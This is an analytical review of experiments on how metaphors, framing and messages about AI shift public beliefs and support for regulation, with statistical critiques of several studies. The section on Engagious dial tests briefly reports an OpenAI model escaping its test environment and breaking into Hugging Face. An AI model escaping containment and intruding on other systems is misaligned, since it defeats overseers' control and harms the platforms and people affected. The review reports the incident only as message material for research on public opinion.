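Several of these cells could be filled differently. Hammers and cars are both tools, but people blame a carmaker for bad brakes and don't blame a hammer's maker for an assault. "Echo" can excuse developers, since Maas notes that the related "mirror" may imply that bias comes from society and not from the technology. It can also make developers seem responsible if listeners take the original voice to be the programmer's.

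Metaphors affect outcomes more directly in court than in surveys. A survey respondent may ignore a comparison, but judges have to fit a new technology under some existing rule, so the analogy they accept can settle the case. The Institute for Law & AI review describes copyright suits in which plaintiffs called image generators "sophisticated collage tools", which suggests infringement. Critics of that comparison preferred an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping copies, which suggests fair use. Similarly, an American judge who likens a chatbot to a search engine may give it some of the legal protection that search engines have.

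### What people say unprompted

A campaigner's metaphor also competes with the ones people already use. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans on Prolific for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They collected about 12,000 answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them into 20 groups with a clustering program and by hand.

The most common groups of metaphors were tools and brains, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants and robots at 8% each. Mirrors, the group closest to "echo", made up 4%, a share that fell over the period. Another 2% compared AI to a lifeform, though often to a plant or tree rather than a rival species. Only 57 people called it a thief, and none of the 20 groups was a race or a weapon.

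This is partly because the question asked how AI works, which prompts comparisons with machines and helpers, whereas "race" describes what AI developers are doing. A question about where AI is taking the world would probably have produced more pessimistic answers.

The answers also changed quickly. Respondents more often compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% on Cheng and colleagues' automated measure.

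Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while people who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less and be less willing to use it. But participants chose their own metaphors, so distrust may have led people to say "thief" rather than the reverse. Trust and willingness to use AI also differ from support for oversight, since a person can use AI every day and still want strict rules for its makers.

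### Crime as a beast or a virus

Researchers have to assign a metaphor at random to find out whether it changes policy views. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people how they would deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. Beasts and viruses therefore each had a clear remedy, as the theory requires.

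In one experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. In one version crime was a "wild beast preying on" Addison, and in the other it was a "virus infecting" the city. The crime statistics were the same in both. Students then wrote down what Addison should do. Coders who didn't know which version a student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and jobs.

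Four further experiments, run online, varied the set-up. The table shows the percentage of people in each group who favoured enforcement.

| How people met the metaphor | What they were asked | Answers counted | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several phrases in the report | Propose a solution | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Propose a solution | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| The word alone, before a report without it | Propose a solution | 220 | 64% | 65% |
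| One word in the first sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The two null results support the theory's account of how metaphors work. Thinking up a synonym for "beast" beforehand had no effect, so having the word in mind wasn't enough. The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence, even though readers then saw it just before answering. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor shapes how people understand what follows, such as a later remark that the city's "defense systems have weakened". In the first experiment, only 3% of readers picked out the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics.

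Changing one word also seemed to matter about twice as much as party. Across the four online experiments, 48% of Republicans favoured enforcement, compared with 40% of everyone else.

But the samples were small, and the 17-point gap in the second experiment has a 95% interval of about 5 to 29 points. It is unclear how much of the gap came from "beast" raising support for enforcement and how much from "virus" lowering it. In the third experiment, both groups read the same report without the metaphor, and 64% of them favoured enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky take this as a sign that both words mattered, because the figure lies between the beast and virus results, but it doesn't differ from either by enough to rule out chance.

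Of the students who read the virus metaphor, 56% still proposed enforcement, and Maas correctly notes in a review that such responses remained the majority. Some later writers have overstated the metaphor's effect. Cheng and colleagues, for example, write that it caused people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment.

### The failed replications and the reply

In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) had people choose from a list of policies and again found an effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated this version four times, once in the Netherlands and three times in the United States. They added a group that read "Crime is a problem" instead of a metaphor. They also tested a version of the report that left out phrases such as "succumbed to crime",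 because these might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds.

None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. The first three had about 250 participants each and could have missed a small effect, so Steen and colleagues ran the fourth with 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, and 53% of those who read "beast" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem". The 95% interval for the beast percentage minus the virus percentage runs from about −10 to 5 points, and a positive difference would support the theory. The 2013 effects were equivalent to differences of roughly 15 points, well outside that range.

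In two of the experiments, participants ranked the policies both before and after reading. Enforcement became more popular whichever word they had read. Steen and colleagues attribute this to simply reading about crime, but the question also changed. Participants first ranked policies for the country's ten largest cities, then for one city with fast-rising crime, where more police may be the sensible answer.

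Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the replications had misclassified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, as enforcement, a classification that Thibodeau and Boroditsky had originally made themselves. In 2011 they had asked people to rate each policy from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), and neighbourhood watch averaged 59. In 2014 it averaged 37, while ratings of the other four had barely changed. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment and in a new one of their own.

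Reclassifying an answer after a null result gives researchers a second chance to find what they expected. The new ratings justify the change, since they came from 242 people, compared with 35 in 2011. But an effect that depends on how one of five policies is classified isn't robust. A second new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. Its 521 participants chose between street patrols and school reform, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky again report an effect.

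They also object that "problem" is not a neutral control, because it is less vivid than "beast" or "virus". The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people who read "beast" and people who read "virus" gave such similar answers in the replications.

An experiment on AI could have the same problem with its answer options. Respondents might think a licensing scheme would slow the race, or that it would help the leading developers keep others out. Researchers would need to find out how respondents see the scheme before deciding what counts as an effect of the "race" metaphor.

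### Across many studies

The crime experiments are a small part of the research on political metaphors. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies, with 34,783 participants in total. It included dissertations and conference papers to limit the bias that arises when null results go unpublished. On average, metaphorical messages moved beliefs and attitudes further in the intended direction than non-metaphorical ones. Burgers had also worked on the failed replications, so the positive result can't be attributed to a team already convinced of the effect.

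They distinguished metaphorical words, such as calling a debate a "battle", from metaphorical concepts, which can organise a text without any such word. A news story about who is ahead in the polls presents an election as a race even if it never uses the word "race". Concepts had larger effects than words.

For AI, this suggests that an article ranking countries by their computer chips may affect policy views more than the word "race" in a headline. But such an article also contains different facts from one about safety testing. A metaphorical concept is usually an emphasis frame, so its larger effect may come from the added content rather than the comparison.

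Experiments may also miss the strongest metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors in critical analyses of political texts were typically more negative and extreme than those tested in experiments. Calling AI an alien invader might therefore affect readers in ways that a milder comparison would not, though they might also dismiss it as overblown.

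### "Amplify", "shred" and "echo"

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, tested metaphors for AI itself and asked about regulation in the same surveys. Its report, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), consists of a brief with recommendations and a methods supplement. The three surveys had 7,867 respondents from an opt-in panel. Each respondent read one short text, or none if in the control group, and then answered questions.

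The supplement dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, so most or all of the answers predate the wide use of chatbots. But it also states that focus groups held in August 2023 shaped the survey texts, so either the dates or the order of events must be wrong.

All the metaphors were about bias. In the "amplify" texts, AI "can amplify bias in society" because it can't recognise or correct biased data. In the "shred" texts, AI breaks data into shreds and uses an algorithm to "tape those shreds of information back together", which distorts the original. In the "echo" texts, people build AI in a biased society, so "these biases are often echoed in AI results". In one version of the "echo" text, AI also "echoes the interests of people in positions of power".

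The supplement's graphs show these changes relative to the control group:

| Text | Statement or outcome | Change | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify | AI is unbiased | −3.99% | Below 5% |
| Amplify | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% | Not significant |
| Echo with power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% | Below 5% |
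| Shred | Any outcome | No published result | |
| Any text | Support for policies | No published result | |

The effects on beliefs are small. They seem to be reported as percentages of the control group's average, not as points on the 100-point scale. If the control group averaged 60, for example, a rise of 6.5% would be about 4 points.

It's also unclear how much the metaphors contributed. The control group read nothing, so any effect could come from the text's explanation of bias. The "echo" metaphor alone had little effect, and the version that worked added a claim about powerful people. One of two plainer texts, built around the saying "garbage in, garbage out", raised agreement on one of the harm measures by 7.24%, slightly more than the best "echo" text.

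The third survey allowed a much better test. Its "echo" and "amplify" texts on bias were almost identical apart from the metaphor, and another text made similar points about human bias without either word. Comparing the groups that read these texts would come close to isolating the metaphor's effect, but the FrameWorks Institute published only comparisons with the group that read nothing.

The graphs show no results on support for regulation, which is the most important gap for policymakers. The missing results from the first survey cover eight policies, including federal approval of training data, compulsory independent audits and a US Department of Artificial Intelligence. They also cover support for halting the use and development of AI at existing companies until an independent ethical assessment was complete. Those from the second survey cover ten policies, such as allowing citizens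 to sue companies whose AI products cause harm.

The brief says that "echo" and "amplify" improved understanding of bias, but doesn't claim that either raised support for a policy in the surveys. Its evidence linking "amplify" to regulation comes from interviews in which participants brought up government regulation, training for programmers and media literacy as solutions. The FrameWorks Institute lists building support for regulation among its aims, so it had good reason to publish a clear rise if it found one. The most likely explanation is that it didn't, but without the figures nobody can rule out a small increase or a fall.

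A small increase would have been hard to detect. If the groups were equal in size, each had around 220 to 230 people. With a typical spread of 20 points on the 100-point scale, the surveys could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

### Thirty tests

The number of comparisons is a further reason for caution about the effects on beliefs. The first survey compared six texts with the control group on five sets of questions: bias, policies, confidence that society can reduce bias, the importance of the issue, and misconceptions about AI. That gives at least $6 \times 5 = 30$ tests. If none of the texts had any effect, the expected number of false positives at the 5% level would be

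$$30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$$

If the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. But all six texts shared a control group, so they weren't independent. If that group happened to be unusually trusting of AI, several texts would seem to work at once. The expected number of false positives is still 1.5, but they tend to cluster, which can look like a consistent pattern.

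Thirty also understates the number of tests. The later surveys tested 12 and 14 texts, which brings the total to 32. With five outcomes per text, that makes 160 tests, or more because the FrameWorks Institute divided some sets of questions into several measures. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 160 tests. The graphs mark five, though there may have been others, since the graphs show only results that support the recommendations. Five results selected from 160 or more tests are weak evidence that the metaphors work.

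A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017. The supplement mentions no correction, and it marks significance without giving exact p-values, so readers can't check which results would remain significant after one. It instead loosens the threshold by treating results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as "marginal" effects that help to reveal broader patterns. At a threshold of 0.10, 30 tests would produce three false positives on average if there were no real effects.

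### The evidence on "tool" and "species"

The FrameWorks Institute's interviews offer some evidence on the "tool" metaphor. According to the institute's brief, people think of technology as a tool for making life easier, and so as basically good. When AI does harm, they blame whoever misused it rather than the company that made it, and they underestimate the need to regulate the industry. The theory would predict this, but interviews can't separate the effect of the metaphor from that of a general liking for technology.

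Yet the same brief recommends describing AI as a computer process without awareness or consciousness, partly because this helps people see it as "a technology, or a tool, designed by humans". In focus groups and interviews, some participants who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured by this description and began to talk about what people could control. The FrameWorks Institute sees this as progress because it wants to draw attention to biased systems in policing, health care and child welfare, but a campaigner worried about humans losing control of AI would see it as a setback. The reassurance is also doubtful, because a system can do things its operators never wanted without being conscious.

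These studies provide no experimental evidence on whether calling AI a "species" or "alien" changes support for oversight. The FrameWorks Institute's candidate metaphors included steroids, telescopes, credit scores and router saws, but no living thing. Cheng and colleagues' 229 lifeform comparisons show that a few people think this way without prompting, and Maas's list shows what such comparisons might bring up in a policy debate. The idea that calling AI a new species would make people want to contain or ban it therefore rests on the theory and on the disputed experiments about crime.

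People also agree less about what to do with a new species than about what to do with a beast in the streets. They protect some species and exterminate others, so the metaphor could make one listener want a ban on AI and another want rights for it. A speaker who calls AI a species usually means that it might reproduce, compete with humans and escape their control. An experiment would need a comparison text that makes those claims in plain words, or researchers would attribute the effect of the claims to the metaphor.

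## Messages about AI's risks and benefits

Researchers use labels and metaphors to test whether people view the same facts differently when the wording changes. A news article or speech about what AI will do gives people new claims, so readers who change their minds may have learned something. Such messages have changed beliefs about AI more reliably than single words have, but their effects on support for rules are smaller and less predictable.

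### Learning and framing

Political scientists often describe an attitude as a weighted sum of considerations:

$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how good or bad someone thinks AI is in one respect, such as jobs or health care, and $w_i$ is how much that judgment counts when they answer the question. A message that only changes the weights is framing in the narrow sense. If a message changes a $v_i$, or adds a consideration the person had never thought of, they have learned something or at least accepted a new claim.

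Suppose someone rates AI −2 for jobs and +2 for health care and gives the two equal weight, so their overall attitude is zero. An article on layoffs might raise the weight they give jobs to three-quarters, which gives $0.75 \times (-2) + 0.25 \times 2 = -1$. Or it might convince them that the job losses will be twice as bad, which gives $0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times 2 = -1$. The survey answer is the same in both cases, so the usual experiment can't show which change occurred.

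If a message works by informing people, it should have the most effect on those who knew least. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a pattern from a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who were less familiar with the subject shifted more (a correlation of −0.38). But people who already knew the arguments may have arrived with higher estimates, which had less room to rise. The study also had no control group, and people who attend a talk on AI and extinction are not typical of the public.

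### One sentence against four hundred words

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested very short messages. The Charles Koch Foundation, a grantmaker that favours free markets, paid for the study. In March 2020, the researchers had 1,936 US adults read a definition of AI. One group also read that some people say AI can make us safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that some people say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read only the definition.

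Bingaman and colleagues asked participants how strongly they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. They reversed the answers on a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4. The "social progress" group averaged 2.59 and the "Pandora's box" group 2.41, a gap of 0.18 with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.29. The control group averaged 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either. But with roughly 500 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 or more, so it can't show which sentence caused the gap.

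Some participants also saw pictures, which had no effect by themselves. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence came with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the alarming one came with Skynet and Ultron, two murderous AIs from films. This half-point gap is between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would typically put the extremes of sixteen such groups about 0.3 points apart.

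The score also measures support for AI but leaves out regulation, and people can support both. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same survey, reports that most Americans supported developing AI and that a majority also favoured regulating it.

In *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) suspected that one sentence was too weak a treatment. In May 2024 they gave people from an online panel a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version, titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described how AI would improve diagnoses, personalise teaching, make work more efficient and make streets safer through facial recognition. The other described risks in the same areas, such as students never learning to write. A control group read only a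 definition. The provost's office at Georgia State University paid for the survey.

The table shows how each article changed the average answer compared with the control group, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits of AI outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
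| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | Not significant | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | Not significant | +0.31 |

The second and third rows are identical, including the p-values, which may be a copying error in the published text. If the figures for developing AI are right, readers of the two articles ended up 0.91 points apart, or 15% of the scale. The single sentences in the 2020 experiment produced a gap of 4.5% on a similar outcome. Longer texts with specific claims therefore seem to have a larger effect, although ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys and may have made people take claims about AI more seriously.

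Support for regulation changed much less than beliefs about AI did. The risks article lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points but raised their rating of the importance of federal regulation by only 0.21 points, or 3.5% of the scale. Perhaps many respondents already rated regulation near the top of the scale. Others may have concluded that AI is harmful without trusting the federal government to fix it.

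The benefits article made people more optimistic without detectably lowering their support for regulation. A company that advertises AI's benefits may win goodwill for its products and still face the same demand for regulation. The effect may depend on which benefit is described, because Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation.

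The comparison with the control group has a weakness, because Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group but 829 and 877 in the other two. If the groups started out equal in size, the filter removed over a third of the people assigned an article, and those who remained were more patient than the control group. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, since both groups faced the same filter.

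The articles also combined several arguments. Readers who became more worried may have reacted to facial recognition, job losses or the general tone, and the design can't separate these effects.

### A politician's forecast about jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used only one argument, AI's effect on the economy, and asked about several policies. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the work, and the Rockwool Foundation Berlin, a research institute, pays one of the researchers.

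Some participants read a short speech by an invented politician, and others read none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. All three speeches contained the same lines about defining the nation's character and building a humane economy, so they differed mainly in the forecast and the promise.

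Among people given no speech, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. A pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one raised it by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic and optimistic groups differed by about 9 points.

Respondents then ticked the policies they favoured from a list of nine, which Battiston and colleagues sorted into five groups. The next table gives the changes compared with no speech, in percentage points, for the 10,877 people who passed an attention check.

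| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −1.5 | +5.5 | +7.8 |
| Tax on firms that use robots | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Constraints on big tech | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Redistribution | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +5.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.4 |

"Constraints on big tech" comes closest to oversight, because it includes stronger regulation of AI and social media as well as breaking up monopolies. A gloomy forecast about jobs raised support for it by 2.5 points, and a rosy forecast raised it by 2.4. Whether the forecast was gloomy or rosy therefore made almost no difference to support for constraining technology companies, although it clearly affected whether people wanted politicians to do something. It also mattered more for a robot tax, which deals directly with job losses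 and had 4 points more support after the gloomy forecast than after the rosy one.

Surprisingly, even people who read an optimistic speech were more supportive of constraining big tech than the control group. Reading any politician's speech about AI may have made the subject seem to need a policy. The difference could also come from the study's design. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and some gave up at that point. The control group took no such test, so it kept more careless respondents, who may have ticked fewer boxes. This would make every speech seem to raise support for many policies by similar amounts, which is roughly what the table shows.

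Battiston and colleagues reweighted their data to match the groups on age, gender, education, income and employment, and the results held up. But reweighting doesn't correct for differences in patience. The effects roughly doubled when they kept only people who had made few mistakes on the questions, which they took as a sign that the main results may be too low. Yet this restriction presumably removed careless people only from the groups that read a speech, which would enlarge the apparent effects even if the speeches did nothing. Differences between the speeches are more trustworthy.

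The effects also varied by country. The gap between the pessimistic and optimistic groups on whether politicians should intervene was 12 points in the United States, 10 in Italy and 5 in Germany.

Battiston and colleagues checked whose minds had changed by using what people had written about AI and jobs before reading a speech. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced speeches led mostly optimists to mention job losses as a reason to act. These results fit the idea that people learned new arguments. They also fit a simpler explanation, that pessimists already mentioned job losses and the speeches couldn't make them do so more often.

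What they could have learned is limited, though. The speeches contained no figures or evidence, only a politician's predictions.

Unusually, the study also gave people a chance to act on their views. Respondents could choose an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic Change.org petition, or none, and could follow a link at the end of the survey to sign it. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only 320 people did, about one in fifteen of those who said they would. Because Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to speeches, their estimates cover only the stated intention to sign. The optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered the share who said they would sign by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention the most but had no detectable effect on that share, so a message can evidently persuade people that politicians should act without making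 them more willing to press for it.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics say that talk of human extinction from AI distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that the distraction suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

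Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on the Prolific panel between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the news would differ between groups in content but not in style.

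The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The Doomsday articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment similarly made readers' views of AI more negative.

If the critics were right, the same headlines should have reduced concern about present harms. The results for that were:

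| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, and the fall then just missed significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found a small rise, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4. The rise of 0.18, which goes against the critics, was the only change in the table that remained significant after adjustment.

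The two results on impact differ by more than chance would easily explain. In the earlier experiment each person rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, while in the third they rated all of them, which may have led them to answer differently. Still, the results show no consistent sign of distraction. In the third experiment, people in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

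However, ratings are a lenient test because someone can give both extinction and bias an 8 out of 10, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Asking people which risk the government should tackle first would test the critics' fear more directly. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks in their first two experiments, but their article relies on the ratings.

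The critics' complaint is also partly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a research funder could move its whole budget from studying bias to studying extinction risk while the public stayed worried about both.

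The published results also don't show whether extinction headlines increase support for rules. The first two experiments included questions about a petition, and the second also included questions on AI policy, but the article reports only beliefs about risks.

### Which risks people say would make them act

Even if extinction warnings don't distract anyone, they may not be worth using in a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that they aren't. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, the organisation behind the research, which wants to mobilise the public to demand safeguards on AI. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

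In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling.

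Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the weakest theme across all groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people didn't reject every message about catastrophe.

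In its simplest form, the score of message $m$ is

$$s_m = \frac{B_m - W_m}{N_m}$$

where $B_m$ is how often respondents picked it as best, $W_m$ how often they picked it as worst, and $N_m$ how often they saw it. Every question produces exactly one best and one worst, so if all messages appear equally often, the scores must average zero. Some theme has to come last, however persuasive it is.

The Seismic Foundation's test had no control group, so Trippenbach and colleagues can say that the jobs message did better than the extinction message, but not that extinction warnings persuade no one. Suppose that 5% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 8% after an extinction message and 12% after a message on jobs. The test would rank extinction below jobs, while an experiment with a control group would also show that the extinction message raised signing by 3 percentage points.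 If the extinction message instead discouraged people and only 3% signed, the ranking would be the same.

Hoes and Gilardi's result and that of Trippenbach and colleagues can both be right because the studies tested different things. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines and measured beliefs about risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another and asked which would prompt action. An extinction warning can convince a person of the danger without making them less worried about bias, and that person may still be more inclined to write to Congress about their children than about extinction.

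The ranking also depends on a few lines of text. One message, in which a user says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Without it, the average was zero. The three lines about extinction also can't represent every way of talking about it.

The gap between promised and actual signatures in Battiston and colleagues' study suggests that people are also poor at predicting what will make them act. In the Seismic Foundation's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

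Trippenbach and colleagues had argued for the result on psychological grounds, claiming that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The first claim, at least, fits poorly with the finding that people who read about extinction took the risk more seriously.

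The third claim has more support. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Their concern rose after every story, but more when the story had an identifiable victim than when it gave statistics. Messages about jobs and children may have scored well partly because people can picture someone losing a job more easily than humanity losing control. If so, a more concrete message about catastrophe might close some of the gap.

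Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to general safeguards, such as testing before release and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They call this plausible but not automatic. Battiston and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. A pessimistic forecast about jobs raised support for a robot tax, compared with an optimistic one, but not for constraints on big tech. Campaigners who use concern about jobs to promote safety testing may therefore increase support for protecting jobs instead.

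### Fear, hope and the belief that rules work

For a master's dissertation, an Oxford student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The "fear" article focused on the dangers, the "hope" article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on humanity's long-term future, helped pay for the study.

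The fear message raised perceived risk the most. In the fear group, 9% of people gave extinction risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% in the control group. With about 300 people per group, the confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 3 to 11 percentage points.

All three articles, however, raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hope article produced the highest average, but the differences among the articles weren't significant, so the study doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. It does suggest that a communicator can talk about solutions without losing support for regulation, even though doing so makes the risk seem smaller.

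People who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, and the hope article made it seem more effective. This fits the weighted sum, because an attitude to a rule depends on whether the rule would work as well as on how bad AI is. Palm and colleagues' risks article, which concentrated on harms, had a large effect on beliefs and a small one on support for regulation, as we would expect if people also needed a reason to think regulation would work. But nobody randomly assigned the belief that regulation works, so some respondents may have rated it as effective because they already liked it.

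Fear had its strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, possibly because people need less faith in officials to want a pause than to want a new agency. The study's author advises caution about all these results because the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles, such as how credible they seemed, could have contributed to the effects.

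### Reactions to a real incident

The most recent evidence comes from focus groups that used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of these tests, held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious does not name a client. In its summary, it calls for "safety guardrails" and presents the messages that worked best in promoting them.

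In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that risks which had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed real.

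This looks like learning, since participants heard about an event that was new to them and revised what they thought possible. It also fits the finding that vivid cases raise concern. But Engagious had no control group and also changed other parts of the script. The new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report dial scores or the number of participants, so the size of the change is unknown.

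Participants also heard an optimistic script, and many didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. Palm and colleagues' benefits article improved people's views, perhaps because it promised more modest benefits, such as more accurate diagnoses. Engagious itself describes the optimistic script's arguments as weak, so the test provides little evidence of how well a good script would do.

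In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. If these results hold in larger samples, the story about Hugging Face may have changed people's fears more than it changed which rules they would accept.

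## Who delivers the message

When Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story about Hugging Face, it changed both the messenger and the message. Conservatives may have doubted the first script because they distrusted Musk, Altman and Amodei, or because a warning that cited no incident sounded vague. A messenger effect is the change in people's answers when the same message comes from a different person or organisation. In the few experiments that measured it for AI, the source mattered much less than the message, but hardly any compared the sources that matter most in politics, such as party leaders.

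### Expertise, self-interest and party loyalty

A listener has good reason to care who is speaking. Suppose someone thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that an independent researcher would warn about it 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. By Bayes' rule, the researcher's warning multiplies the odds of danger by

$$\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{safe})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

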